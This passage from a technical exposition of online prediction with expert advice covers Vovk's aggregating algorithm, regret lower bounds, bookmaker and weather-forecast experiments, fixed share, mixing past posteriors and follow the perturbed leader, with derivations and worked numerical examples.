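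With $\eta = 3$ the weights move too fast. The learner loses 0.25 in the round with outcome 1, then predicts 0.885 and loses 0.783 when the next outcome is 0. Its total loss over the two rounds is 1.033, while each expert loses exactly 1. The weights are then equal again and the cycle repeats, so the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

A learner can also scale the losses by too large a factor while keeping a correct $\eta$ in the substitution function. Call the factor $\kappa$, with $\kappa > \eta$. Losses are non-negative, so $e^{-\kappa\ell} \le e^{-\eta\ell}$, and the steps of the lemma's proof give

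$$\text{learner's loss} \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{\eta}\, L^* + \frac{\ln N}{\eta}.$$

The general bound of Haussler and colleagues has this form, with separate constants for the update and the prediction. The comparison term is now multiplied by a factor above one, which they avoid by setting $\kappa = \eta$. With $\kappa = 3$ and $\eta = 2$, the learner's total loss on the alternating outcomes is about 551 over 1,000 rounds. Each expert's total loss is 500, and the bound is 750.

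### Whether the factor can be improved

For losses with two outcomes that meet the conditions of their formula for the mixability constant, Haussler and colleagues proved that every learner's worst-case regret is at least

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\eta} - o(1)\Big) \ln N,$$

where $\eta$ is the mixability constant and $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as $N$ and $T$ grow. This holds even for a learner who knows $T$ in advance.

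Their proof pits the learner against random experts and random outcomes. If the expected regret is large, some particular sequence must produce a regret at least that large. For squared error, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Each outcome is a fair coin flip. In each round every expert flips a coin of its own and predicts either $\frac12 + h$ or $\frac12 - h$, for some small $h$.
2. The learner can do no better than to predict $\frac12$, for a loss of $\frac14$ per round.
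3. An expert's loss in a round is $\frac14 + h^2 + h$ or $\frac14 + h^2 - h$, with equal chances. On average an expert therefore loses $Th^2$ more than the learner over $T$ rounds.
4. An expert's total loss has a standard deviation of $h\sqrt{T}$. When $N$ and $T$ are large, the luckiest of the $N$ experts ends up about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations below the average.
5. The learner's expected regret is therefore about $h\sqrt{2T\ln N} - Th^2$. This is largest at $h = \sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$, where it equals $\frac12 \ln N$.

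Since $\eta = 2$, this matches the upper bound $(\ln N)/\eta$. The experts in this construction have no skill and barely differ from one another. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, $h$ is 0.019, so every prediction is either 0.481 or 0.519. For other losses, the proof replaces $\frac12$ with a prediction at which the ratio in the formula for $1/\eta$ is close to its largest value, and uses a coin for which that prediction is best.

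This argument needs many experts. A theorem of Chris Watkins covers every $N \ge 2$, showing that no learner can guarantee a loss within less than $(\ln N)/\eta$ of the best expert's. Vovk and Zhdanov derive it from Vovk's 1998 results on large pools of experts. Suppose a learner could always keep its loss within some amount $A$ of the best of $N$ experts. Given $N^2$ experts, it could divide them into $N$ groups of $N$, combine each group, and then combine the $N$ results, staying within $2A$ of the best expert. With $m$ rounds of combining, it could handle $N^m$ experts and stay within $mA$ of the best. The ratio of this bound to the logarithm of the number of experts is $A/\ln N$ for every $m$. If $A$ were below $(\ln N)/\eta$, the bound would therefore fall below the known lower bound for large pools once $m$ was large enough, which is a contradiction.

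The theorem assumes that the set of predictions is compact, that the loss is continuous in the prediction and bounded below, and that some prediction has a finite loss under every outcome. It sets no limit on the number of rounds. For two possible outcomes, Chernov and Vovk conclude from the theorem that a learner can guarantee regret of at most $(\ln N)/\eta$ if and only if the loss is $\eta$-mixable.

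Replacing the exponential update with another from the same family doesn't lower the worst-case bound either. Each update in this family uses a different measure of distance between the old weights and the new ones, and earlier researchers had conjectured that the best update might depend on the loss. Mhammedi and Williamson proved, under smoothness conditions, that the exponential update, which corresponds to Shannon entropy, gives the lowest worst-case bound in the family for every mixable loss.

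All these results concern regret against the best single expert. They don't show whether the converted square-root bounds, or the bounds for sequences of experts, can be improved.

### Where the regret can be smaller

A worst-case bound can be exact and still overstate the regret on most data. One reason is that several experts may do about equally well. If $k$ of the $N$ experts each have a total loss of $L^*$, the log-loss proof can keep all $k$ of their terms instead of one, and the regret is at most

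$$\frac{1}{\eta} \ln \frac{N}{k}.$$

The learner's loss can also be below the mix loss. In the alternating example with $\eta = 2$, both experts have a total loss of 500 after 1,000 rounds, so the mix losses add up to exactly 500. The learner's total is 470.5, and the whole difference comes from the substitution function. This gain is almost zero for the random experts in the lower bound, because their predictions stay close to $\frac12$, where the curve of exponentiated squared errors is nearly straight when $\eta = 2$.

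### Bookmakers as experts

Vovk and Zhdanov tested the aggregating algorithm on betting odds, with bookmakers as the experts and Brier loss as the score. Their football data covered 8,999 matches in English leagues from 2005 to 2009, with eight bookmakers and three possible results. The tennis data covered 10,087 matches from 2004 to 2007, with four bookmakers and two possible results.

Bookmakers quote odds instead of probabilities. If the odds on a result are $a$, a successful bet of one pound returns $a$ pounds, so $1/a$ is roughly the bookmaker's probability. These numbers add up to more than one because they include the bookmaker's profit margin. Vovk and Zhdanov used a correction due to Victor Khutsishvili:

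$$p_i = a_i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \text{with } \gamma \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i p_i = 1.$$

The formula comes from double bets. A bookmaker who considers two events independent multiplies their odds to price a bet on both, and their probabilities multiply too. So if the same function turns every probability into odds, it must be a power function.

For odds of 1.5, 4 and 7, the power formula gives probabilities of 0.648, 0.227 and 0.125. Dividing each $1/a_i$ by their sum, as Vovk and Zhdanov did in an earlier version of the study, gives 0.629, 0.236 and 0.135. The power formula reduces the probabilities of unlikely results more, and bettors tend to bet too much on those results. It lowered every bookmaker's total Brier loss, by between 0.7 and 5.8 points in football and between 1.3 and 11.6 in tennis.

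The Brier loss is 1-mixable, so the learner's regret is at most $\ln 8 = 2.079$ in football and $\ln 4 = 1.386$ in tennis. The table shows the largest regret at any point in the data, with the bound in brackets. The weighted average method uses the same kind of weights but predicts with the weighted average of the forecasts.

| Method | Football | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregating algorithm, $\eta = 1$ | 1.232 (2.079) | 1.112 (1.386) |
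| Weighted average, $\eta$ chosen for the best guarantee | 1.408 (11.090) | 2.058 (5.545) |
| Weighted average, $\eta = 1$ | 1.226 (none) | 1.121 (none) |

The aggregating algorithm's extra loss over the best bookmaker was 59% of what the bound allows in football and 80% in tennis. Both amounts are tiny compared with the bookmakers' total losses, which ranged from 5,585.7 to 5,596.6 points in football and from 3,935.3 to 3,953.8 in tennis. The algorithm stayed much closer to the best bookmaker than the bookmakers were to one another. The results hardly changed when the algorithm waited for all simultaneous matches to finish before updating its weights.

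The weighted average needs a much smaller $\eta$ for its guarantee, $3/16$ in football and $1/4$ in tennis. In tennis, this smaller $\eta$ made its largest regret almost twice that of the aggregating algorithm. With $\eta = 1$, it did about as well as the aggregating algorithm in both sports. On these data, the choice of $\eta$ mattered much more than the substitution function, though the substitution function does provide a guarantee at $\eta = 1$.

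Vovk and Zhdanov also tried methods that make less use of the loss function:

- **The weak aggregating algorithm** works for any bounded convex loss and averages the forecasts with weights that react less and less strongly to losses as time goes on. The best bound they cite for it allows a regret of about 388 in football. Its actual regret stayed below $\ln 8$ there for all reasonable parameter values, but in tennis it stayed below $\ln 4$ only for a narrow range of them.
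- **Hedge** follows one randomly chosen bookmaker in each match. It exceeded the aggregating algorithm's guarantee in both sports, whatever its parameter.
- **Three simple rules** followed the bookmaker with the best record so far, averaged all the bookmakers equally, or used the Bayesian mixture for log loss. None was consistently poor, but each failed badly on some natural part of the data.

Mhammedi and Williamson later tried to improve on the aggregating algorithm for data where the best expert predicts badly for a while. Their variant reduces the penalty for experts with a high average loss, so that such an expert regains its weight sooner. In a constructed example with Brier loss and two possible outcomes, the same outcome occurs in every round. One expert always gives it probability $\frac12$, while the other gives it $\frac14$ for 50 rounds and $\frac34$ after that. From round 150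 on, the second expert has the lower total loss. The aggregating algorithm's total loss is then about $\ln 2$ higher than this expert's, while the variant's is at least about 5 lower.

The variant also beat the aggregating algorithm on the betting data of Vovk and Zhdanov, and its regret was negative on two data sets. The lower bound implies that no such correction can help on every sequence, and on some sequences this one could lead to a large regret. A learner can limit that risk by using another copy of the aggregating algorithm to combine the two algorithms as experts. The total loss is then at most $(\ln 2)/\eta$ more than that of the better algorithm.

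### Mixing weather forecasts

Weather services, like the football forecaster, have several good models and no clear best one. *AdaWeather* (Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combined five systems that forecast a probability distribution for the temperature two metres above the ground. Three are machine-learning models (NVIDIA's FCN3 and Google's FGN and GenCast), and the other two are the ensemble forecasts of the European and Canadian weather services. The forecasts covered India on a quarter-degree grid, at six lead times from 12 to 72 hours. The score was the CRPS, measured against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

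The study compares the learner with the best fixed mixture of the five forecasts, which is a harder target than the best single model. Under the CRPS, a mixture that gives model $i$ the share $p_i$ has a total loss of

$$\sum_i p_i L_i \;-\; \frac12 \sum_{i,j} p_i p_j B_{ij},$$

where $L_i$ is model $i$'s total loss and $B_{ij}$ measures how much models $i$ and $j$ disagree. If two models are equally good, an even mixture of them beats both by a quarter of their disagreement.

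The method, called VT-MOS, treats every possible mixture as an expert. It starts with equal weight on all of them and applies the CRPS substitution function, with integrals in place of sums. In practice it approximates the integrals with 1,000 randomly drawn mixtures. For temperatures between $A$ and $B$ and $N$ models, Dhanuka and colleagues prove that the regret against the best fixed mixture is at most

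$$\frac{(B-A)(N-1)}{2} \ln T + C,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $T$. The factor $(B-A)/2$ is $1/\eta$ for the CRPS. What remains is a cost of $\ln T$ for each freely adjustable share, the same rate of growth as for Laplace's rule of succession under log loss.

The guarantee is weak over two years. With a range of 40 degrees, five models and daily forecasts, the logarithmic term alone is about 530 degrees, while VT-MOS's total loss over that time, at its average score, would be only about 380. The guarantee against the best single model is $20 \ln 5$, or about 32 degrees.

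The experiment also included a U-Net, a neural network that learned from forecasts from 2019 to 2022 how much weight to give each model at each place. The researchers used it both on its own and as an extra expert. They tested everything on data from 2024 and 2025.

| Method | Average CRPS, in degrees |
|---|---|
| VT-MOS with the U-Net as an extra expert | 0.503 |
| VT-MOS | 0.515 |
| Baseline named after Vovk's algorithm | 0.537 |
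| U-Net alone | 0.541 |
| MoWE, an earlier neural network for mixing forecasts | 0.557 |
| FCN3, the best single model | 0.583 |
| Equal weights | 0.699 |

VT-MOS with the U-Net had an average loss 14% lower than that of the best single model. The researchers could compute the best fixed mixture only for a small patch of northern India. There, the combined method's regret grew slowly, and the growth looked logarithmic.

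The comparison with Vovk's algorithm is less informative than it seems, because the baseline does not run the aggregating algorithm with its proper settings. It predicts with a plain weighted average and multiplies the losses by a factor of 1. For a range of 40 degrees, the guarantee requires that factor to be at most 0.05 with the substitution function, or 0.0125 with plain averaging. The baseline also did worse than equal weights in all ten cities for which Dhanuka and colleagues give separate results. In Delhi it scored 1.055, against 0.885 for equal weights and 0.644 for FCN3 alone. This is hard to reconcile with the baseline's good average over the whole country.

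The published formula for VT-MOS multiplies past losses by 2, which agrees with the theorem's $2/(B-A)$ only if the temperatures are first rescaled to a range of length one. The two methods differ in their experts, in how they combine forecasts and possibly in how far they exceed the permitted $\eta$, so the gap between 0.515 and 0.537 cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

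## Bayesian mixing, the forward algorithm and mixtures of past posteriors

The Bayesian mixture meets both conditions of the lemma, and its converted form is the aggregating algorithm, which combined the bookmakers' forecasts. Write $L_t^e$ for expert $e$'s total loss over the first $t$ rounds. The learner's weights are then

$$w_t(e) = \frac{w(e)\, e^{-\eta L_{t-1}^e}}{\sum_j w(j)\, e^{-\eta L_{t-1}^j}},$$

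and the substitution function turns them into a prediction. Vovk introduced this algorithm in 1990, two decades before the lemma. He lists among its special cases the Bayesian mixture under log loss and Cover's universal portfolios, a method for dividing money among investments.

### Vovk's identity

Let $m_t = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_e w_t(e)\, e^{-\eta\,\ell_t^e}$ be the mix loss of round $t$, where $\ell_t^e$ is expert $e$'s loss in that round. Vovk's analysis rests on the identity

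$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln \sum_e w(e)\, e^{-\eta L_T^e}.$$

*Proof.* Let $W_t = \sum_e w(e)\, e^{-\eta L_t^e}$, so that $W_0 = 1$. As in the proof for log loss, the weighted average $\sum_e w_t(e)\, e^{-\eta\,\ell_t^e}$ equals $W_t/W_{t-1}$. The mix losses $m_t = \frac{1}{\eta}(\ln W_{t-1} - \ln W_t)$ therefore add up to $-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln W_T$. ∎

By mixability, the learner's total loss is at most the right-hand side of the identity. Keeping only expert $e$'s term gives the converted bound, $L_T^e + \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{w(e)}$.

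The left-hand side is the total loss of Vovk's imaginary learner, which he calls the aggregating pseudo-algorithm. In the lemma's imaginary log-loss game, the Bayesian mixture's total log loss is $-\ln W_T$, which is $\eta$ times the pseudo-algorithm's loss. Vovk keeps the real experts but lets the learner make impossible predictions. Koolen and van Erven invent the experts instead and keep the learner's predictions possible.

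Vovk also gives the identity a probabilistic reading. Imagine a random predictor who draws one expert from the prior weights and copies that expert in every round. If this predictor's total loss is at most $L$ with probability at least $p$, then $W_T \ge p\, e^{-\eta L}$, and the learner's total loss is at most

$$L + \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

The random predictor is a way of describing prior weights, and the learner never makes a random draw. This description is useful when the pool of experts is too large to list.

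### Expert hidden Markov models

The aggregating algorithm's bound compares its loss with that of a single expert. To compete with a strategy that switches between experts, we can treat every sequence of experts $e_1, \dots, e_T$ as an expert. But ten experts and 1,000 rounds give $10^{1000}$ sequences, far too many to keep a weight for each.

The calculation becomes feasible if the random predictor's next step depends only on its current state, because all sequences that are in the same state can share one weight. An expert hidden Markov model describes such a predictor by three sets of probabilities:

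- the starting probability $p_0(q)$ of each hidden state $q$;
- the transition probability $p(q \to q')$ of moving from state $q$ to state $q'$ between rounds;
- the expert-choice probability $p(e \mid q)$ of copying expert $e$ while in state $q$.

The Bayesian mixture is the model with one state per expert, the prior weights as starting probabilities, and no movement between states.

The forward algorithm keeps a probability $\lambda_t(q)$ for each state, beginning with $\lambda_1 = p_0$. After conversion, one round goes as follows:

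1. The learner computes the mixing weights $w_t(e) = \sum_q \lambda_t(q)\, p(e \mid q)$ and passes them to the substitution function.
2. After the outcome, it multiplies each $\lambda_t(q)$ by $\sum_e p(e \mid q)\, e^{-\eta\,\ell_t^e}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.
3. It moves the probability along the transitions. The new probability of $q'$ is the sum over $q$ of the rescaled probability of $q$ times $p(q \to q')$.

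Under log loss the rule predicts with a mixture, and the experts enter its weights only through their past losses, so it meets both conditions. Let $\pi(e_1, \dots, e_T)$ be the probability that the model copies exactly this sequence of experts. The log-loss proof for the Bayesian mixture works with sequences in place of experts, and the lemma turns its bound into

$$\text{learner's total loss} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t^{e_t} + \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{\pi(e_1,\dots,e_T)}.$$

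Step 3 takes the most time. With $|Q|$ states it may involve $|Q|^2$ transitions, so $T$ rounds take time proportional to at most $|Q|^2\,T$. Koolen and de Rooij draw each model as a graph, and the running time is proportional to the number of arrows. They reduce that number with "silent" states, which pass probability on without choosing an expert.

The transition probabilities can express prior knowledge about likely switches. Vovk considers a learner who fits polynomials to data under squared error and expects to need higher degrees as the data accumulate. The hidden state is the current degree, which starts at zero and goes up by one with probability $\alpha$ after each round. Because a switch always raises the degree by one, the regret bound includes a term for the timing of the switches but not for the choice of the next expert.

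Vovk's treatment of overconfident experts uses the expert-choice probabilities instead. The model uses one expert throughout, but in each round it replaces that expert's prediction with a safe one, such as $\frac12$, with probability $\alpha$. Suppose an expert makes 20 overconfident predictions in 1,000 rounds and $\alpha = 0.02$. Specifying those 20 rounds adds 98 to the bound under log loss. The replacements still improve the bound if the expert gave the actual outcomes of those rounds probabilities below about 0.4%, or gave any one of them probability zero. Under squared error, specifying the rounds adds 49, but the safe predictions can reduce the loss by at most $\frac34$ in each of them, or 15 in total. The bound, though still valid, is therefore weaker than the one for the plain aggregating algorithm.

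### Fixed share

The best-known expert hidden Markov model is fixed share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1995 for data whose best expert changes from time to time. They proposed it as an alternative to the aggregating algorithm, but Vovk showed that it is the aggregating algorithm applied to sequences of experts.

There is one hidden state per expert. The model starts with each of the $N$ experts equally likely. After each round it stays with the same expert with probability $1-\alpha$, and with probability $\alpha$ it moves to one of the other $N-1$ experts, chosen at random. If $v_t(e)$ is expert $e$'s weight after the loss update and rescaling, the next weight is

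$$w_{t+1}(e) = (1-\alpha)\, v_t(e) + \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne e} v_t(j).$$

Here is one update for three experts under squared error, with $\eta = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$.

| Expert | Weight before | Loss | $e^{-2 \times \text{loss}}$ | After the loss update | After sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.278 | 0.766 | 0.701 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.923 | 0.141 | 0.170 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.607 | 0.093 | 0.129 |

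The learner needs only about $N$ operations per round, rather than $N^2$, even though there is a transition between every pair of experts. It computes the total weight once, then subtracts each expert $e$'s own weight to get the sum over the other experts.

A sequence with $k$ switches has probability $\frac1N \big(\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\big)^k (1-\alpha)^{T-k-1}$ under this model. The converted bound on the learner's loss beyond that of the sequence is therefore

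$$\frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\ln N + k\ln(N-1) + k \ln\frac1\alpha + (T-k-1)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\Big).$$

With $N = 10$, $T = 1000$, four switches and $\alpha = 4/999$, the four terms in brackets are 2.3, 8.8, 22.1 and 4.0. They add up to an overhead of 37.2 under log loss, which becomes 18.6 under squared error with outcomes 0 and 1. A Bayesian mixture with equal weights on all of the roughly $2.7 \times 10^{15}$ sequences with exactly four switches would guarantee a log-loss overhead of 35.5. Fixed share's guarantee is within 1.7 of that, and it stores only ten numbers.

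Sharing also keeps every expert's weight at or above $\alpha/(N-1)$, here about 0.00044. An expert that becomes the best can therefore take over after gaining roughly $\ln(1/0.00044) = 7.7$ on the others in log loss, or 3.9 in squared error. Under the plain aggregating algorithm, an expert that has fallen 100 behind in squared error has to make up nearly all of that gap before it can take over.

Koolen and de Rooij use a slightly different version, in which a switch draws the next expert from the prior and so may pick the same expert again. In the example, the overhead of their version is 37.6 with the same $\alpha$. Multiplying $\alpha$ by $N/(N-1)$ in their version makes the two identical.

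The best switching rate for this bound, $\alpha = k/(T-1)$, doesn't depend on $\eta$, because $\alpha$ never multiplies a loss. A learner who has tuned $\alpha$ for log loss can therefore keep the same value for another mixable loss. The learner usually doesn't know $k$, so the table shows the guarantee for the same four switches when $\alpha$ is ten times too small or too large.

| Switching rate | Overhead, log loss | Overhead, squared error |
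|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 42.8 | 21.4 |
| 0.004 | 37.2 | 18.6 |
| 0.04 | 64.6 | 32.3 |
| Learned from the data | 41.6 | 20.8 |

For the last row, Vovk lets the random predictor draw $\alpha$ as well, from the density $\varepsilon\alpha^{\varepsilon-1}$ with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. This replaces the two terms that contain $\alpha$ with $(k+\varepsilon)\ln T$ and a term that is at most 4.73. The algorithm is slower, because round $t$ now takes time proportional to $t$. Koolen and de Rooij describe a compromise by Monteleoni and Jaakkola, who spread the prior over about $\sqrt T$ well-chosen values of $\alpha$.

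If losses never exceed 1, the learner can also make the probability of switching depend on the loss. In Herbster and Warmuth's variable share, the random predictor leaves an expert who has just lost $\ell$ with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^\ell$, so it never leaves an expert without loss. Vovk's bound for this rule is

$$k + \frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\ln N + k\ln(N-1) + k\ln\frac1\alpha + L\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\Big),$$

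where $L$ is the total loss of the reference sequence. The number of rounds has disappeared. If the best sequence with four switches loses only 20 in total, the squared-error guarantee with $\alpha = 1/6$ is 15.0, compared with 18.6 for fixed share. Variable share is not an expert hidden Markov model, because its transitions depend on the experts' losses.

### Mixing past posteriors

Fixed share incurs about $\ln N$ of extra loss at every switch to identify the new expert, even if that expert has been the best before. In 2000, Yoav Freund asked for an efficient method that avoids this when the best experts all come from a small pool within a much larger set. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, solved the problem by mixing the learner's earlier weights into its current ones.

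Let $\rho_0$ be the prior weights, and let $\rho_t$ be the weights after the loss update of round $t$. The learner stores all of them. For the next round it takes a weighted average,

$$\rho_t(e) \propto w_t(e)\, e^{-\eta\,\ell_t^e}, \qquad w_{t+1}(e) = \sum_{j=0}^{t} \beta_{t+1}(j)\, \rho_j(e),$$

where the numbers $\beta_{t+1}(0), \dots, \beta_{t+1}(t)$ sum to one. The choice of these numbers is called a mixing scheme, and it includes the earlier algorithms.

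| Mixing scheme | Share for the latest weights, $\rho_t$ | Share for earlier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregating algorithm | $1$ | none |
| Fixed share | $1-\alpha$ | $\alpha$ for the prior, $\rho_0$ |
| Uniform past | $1-\alpha$ | $\alpha/t$ for each of $\rho_0, \dots, \rho_{t-1}$ |
| Decaying past | $1-\alpha$ | $\alpha$, divided in proportion to $(t-j)^{-\gamma}$ |

An expert that dominated the weights in round 50 has a large share of $\rho_{50}$, so mixing a little of $\rho_{50}$ into every new set of weights lets that expert regain weight quickly. The algorithm meets both conditions because its recursion uses only past losses. It is also fast under the uniform past scheme, because the learner needs only the running sum of the stored weights.

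In *Putting Bayes to sleep*, Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth call this self-referential updating "rather peculiar". A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every sequence of experts at the start and then only conditions on the outcomes. Here the stored distributions are mixtures of earlier ones, so they are not Bayesian posteriors, despite the name, as Koolen and van Erven point out.

The difference shows up if we try to read the mixing scheme as a prior over partitions of the rounds into groups, with one expert for each group, because the probabilities of the partitions can sum to less than 1. Suppose each round $t$ picks an earlier round as its predecessor, with probabilities $\beta_t$, where picking 0 means a fresh start, and rounds linked by these picks form a group. Two later rounds may pick the same predecessor, but in a partition a round has at most one immediate successor in its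 group. With three rounds, $\alpha = 0.1$ and the uniform past scheme, rounds 2 and 3 both pick round 1 with probability $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$, so the valid partitions have a total probability of 0.955.

The bound survives with this incomplete distribution. For a partition $\mathcal{C}$ of the rounds into groups, let $\beta(\mathcal{C})$ be the product over all rounds of the probability of picking the right predecessor. With equal prior weights, the converted algorithm's total loss exceeds that of the best expert for each group by at most

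$$\frac{1}{\eta}\Big(|\mathcal{C}|\ln N + \ln\frac{1}{\beta(\mathcal{C})}\Big),$$

where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of groups. The first term is the cost of naming one expert per group, and the second is the cost of encoding the partition. Koolen and van Erven strengthened the result by proving that the probability the algorithm gives to the data is at least the sum of the contributions of all partitions, where the original bound kept only one.

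Suppose two of a million experts take turns being the best, in 20 blocks of 50 rounds each. With $\alpha = 19/999$, we get the following guarantees.

| Method | Overhead, log loss | Overhead, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 370.4 | 185.2 |
| Mixing past posteriors, uniform past | 235.4 | 117.7 |
| Bayesian mixture over all sequences with two experts and 19 switches | 119.3 | 59.7 |

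The last method is impractical because it would have to track an enormous number of sequences. Much of the gap between its bound and the bound for mixing past posteriors comes from the term for returning to an expert. The uniform past scheme adds $\ln t$ to its bound to pick out one earlier round, even though with only two experts in the pool there is only one other expert to switch to. Bousquet and Warmuth (2001) acknowledged in the conference version of their paper that the bounds count the encoding of the boundaries between sections twice.

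With few experts, fixed share has the better bound. Each switch adds a constant amount to its bound, whereas under the uniform past scheme that amount grows with $\ln t$ and is larger once $t$ exceeds $N-1$. With ten experts, that happens after nine rounds.

### Experts that learn

An expert may be learning from the data, and then its "loss on a group of rounds" is ambiguous. Koolen and van Erven illustrate this with a block of ones, a block of zeros and another block of ones, predicted by Laplace's rule of succession. If each block has 50 outcomes, the rule's total log loss is 97.8 when it learns from all 150, while two copies, one that sees only the ones and one that sees only the zeros, have a combined loss of 8.5.

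The learner can't work out what such copies would predict if the expert is a black box. Koolen and van Erven therefore assume that the learning expert is an expert hidden Markov model built on simpler base experts. Their algorithm, evolving past posteriors, stores and mixes past distributions over the model's hidden states instead of over experts. After each loss update, it also applies the model's transitions. In the example, the uniform past scheme with $\alpha = 2/149$ encodes the partition with a code length of 19.1, so the algorithm's log loss is at most 27.7.

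The two versions differ in what happens to a copy while it is not in use. In the freezing version, the copy stops and later resumes where it left off. In the sleeping version, the copy's hidden state keeps changing unobserved, so the algorithm applies the transitions to all the stored distributions after every round. Both versions have the same bound on the extra loss due to the partition. Under the uniform past scheme, sleeping is as fast as the forward algorithm, and so is freezing if the model has finitely many states.

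To convert the algorithm to another loss, the learner feeds it $\eta$ times the base experts' losses and applies the substitution function once, to the base experts' predictions. As a result, the bound uses the mix loss that each copy would accumulate on its own group, which can be a little higher than the actual loss of a copy that applied the substitution function itself.

Separate copies don't always help. In their paper on fixed share, Koolen and van Erven note that if the data follow one pattern throughout and the experts learn it at different speeds, every expert should see all the data.

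### Competing with a moving target

Bounds that count switches become useless if the best predictor changes a little in every round. In a regression, for example, the best coefficients may drift steadily, which amounts to $T-1$ switches. Zhang and colleagues measure the drift by its length instead. Let $u_1, \dots, u_T$ be any sequence of parameter vectors with $d$ entries each, from a bounded set, and let

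$$P_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert u_t - u_{t-1}\rVert_2$$

be the total distance it travels. The learner's dynamic regret is its total loss minus the total loss of this moving sequence.

Their algorithm is fixed share on a continuum of experts, one for each parameter vector. It starts from a Gaussian distribution, multiplies the density by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$ after each outcome, and then mixes in a share of $1/T$ of the starting Gaussian. For an $\eta$-mixable loss that is also smooth in the parameters, with $\eta$ treated as a constant, they proved in 2025 that the dynamic regret is at most of order

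$$d \log T\,\big(1 + T^{1/3} P_T^{2/3}\big).$$

The learner does not need to know $P_T$.

The proof replaces each target $u_t$ with a narrow Gaussian of width $\sigma$ around it. The learner's real loss is at most its mix loss, as in the last step of the lemma's proof. The remaining excess loss has two main parts. Following the moving Gaussian adds about $d\,P_T \log T/\sigma$, which grows as $\sigma$ shrinks because a narrower Gaussian is harder to follow. Using a Gaussian instead of the exact point $u_t$ adds about $d\,T\sigma^2$. Setting $\sigma = (P_T/T)^{1/3}$ balances the two, apart from the logarithm, and gives the rate above. The learner doesn't have to choose $\sigma$, since it appears only in the proof.

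For convex losses in general, the best possible rate is $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$. With a million rounds and $P_T = 1$, that is about 1,400, compared with 100 for $T^{1/3}P_T^{2/3}$, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dimension. Baby and Wang had already achieved the faster dependence on $T$ and $P_T$ for exp-concave losses in 2021, but with a factor of $d^{10/3}$ instead of $d$. For 20 parameters, these factors are about 21,700 and 20. When the learner predicts a single number under squared error, the new rate matches the old one and only the proof is simpler. The known lower bound for squared error grows like $d^{1/3}$, so the right dependence on the dimension is still open.

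In linear and logistic regression, the substitution function may produce a prediction that no single parameter vector would give, whereas the earlier methods for these problems always predict with a single parameter vector. Zhang and colleagues also give a version for exp-concave losses that predicts with a single parameter vector and keeps the factor of $d$, but its projection step is hard to compute. Even the simpler version takes time proportional to $t$ in round $t$ for squared error, and for logistic loss it has to estimate averages by random sampling.

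## Follow the perturbed leader, and rules that fail the conditions

The simplest way to use the experts' records is follow the leader, in which the learner in each round copies the expert with the smallest total loss so far. Follow the perturbed leader first adds noise to these totals. The learner draws a random number $Z^e$ for each expert from a fixed distribution and copies the expert with the smallest $L_{t-1}^e - Z^e$. The idea goes back to James Hannan in the 1950s. *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (Kalai and Vempala, 2005) developed it into a fast method for large structured problems.

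Koolen and van Erven list both rules among those their lemma covers. Follow the leader puts weight one on the leader, or splits it equally in a tie, and the leader depends only on past losses. For the perturbed version, the mixing weight of an expert is its chance of leading. If $F$ is the distribution function of the noise, that chance is

$$w_t(e) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,1 - F\Big(L_{t-1}^e - \min_{j \ne e}\big(L_{t-1}^j - Z^j\big)\Big)\Big],$$

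where the expectation is over the other experts' noise. Li and Tewari (2018), in *Beyond the Hazard Rate*, give the same formula in terms of gains. The experts enter it only through their total losses, so a log-loss rule that predicts with the mixture $\sum_e w_t(e)\, p_t^e$ meets both conditions.

### Drawing an expert or averaging over the draw

In the usual follow the perturbed leader algorithm, the learner draws the noise, copies one expert and incurs that expert's loss, so its expected loss in a round is $\sum_e w_t(e)\,\ell_t^e$. The converted rule draws no noise and instead passes the probabilities $w_t(e)$ to the substitution function. Its loss is at most the mix loss, which never exceeds that expected loss.

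Suppose one expert predicts 0, another predicts 1, and each has an even chance of leading. Under squared error, the usual algorithm has an expected loss of 0.5 whichever outcome occurs. The mix loss for $\eta = 2$ is 0.283, and the substitution function predicts $\frac12$, for a loss of 0.25. *Online Linear Optimization via Smoothing* (Abernethy, Lee and colleagues, 2014) studies problems where the reward is linear in the weights, so playing the average has the same expected result as drawing from it, whereas under mixable losses averaging does better.

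It follows that any bound on the expected loss of the usual algorithm also bounds the converted rule. Kalai and Vempala prove one for losses between 0 and 1 and exponential noise with mean $1/\varepsilon$:

$$\text{expected total loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\Big(L^* + \frac{\ln N}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

The proof counts changes of leader. Each change adds at most 1 to the learner's loss beyond that of the final leader. If the current leader incurs loss $c$, it falls behind with probability at most $\varepsilon c$, so the expected number of changes is at most $\varepsilon$ times the learner's expected total loss. More noise means fewer changes, but it also makes it more likely that the final leader is ahead only because of the noise, which accounts for the term $(\ln N)/\varepsilon$.

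With two experts and $L^* = 500$, the best choice is $\varepsilon \approx 0.036$, and the regret bound is about 39. The converted Bayesian mixture guarantees regret of at most 0.35 under squared error. In *Follow the Leader with Dropout Perturbations*, Van Erven, Kotłowski and Warmuth (2014) avoid choosing $\varepsilon$ by randomly setting each past loss to 0 or 1 before picking the leader. Their noise depends on the experts' losses, which the past-loss condition allows, but the worst-case regret still grows like $\sqrt{L^* \ln N}$.

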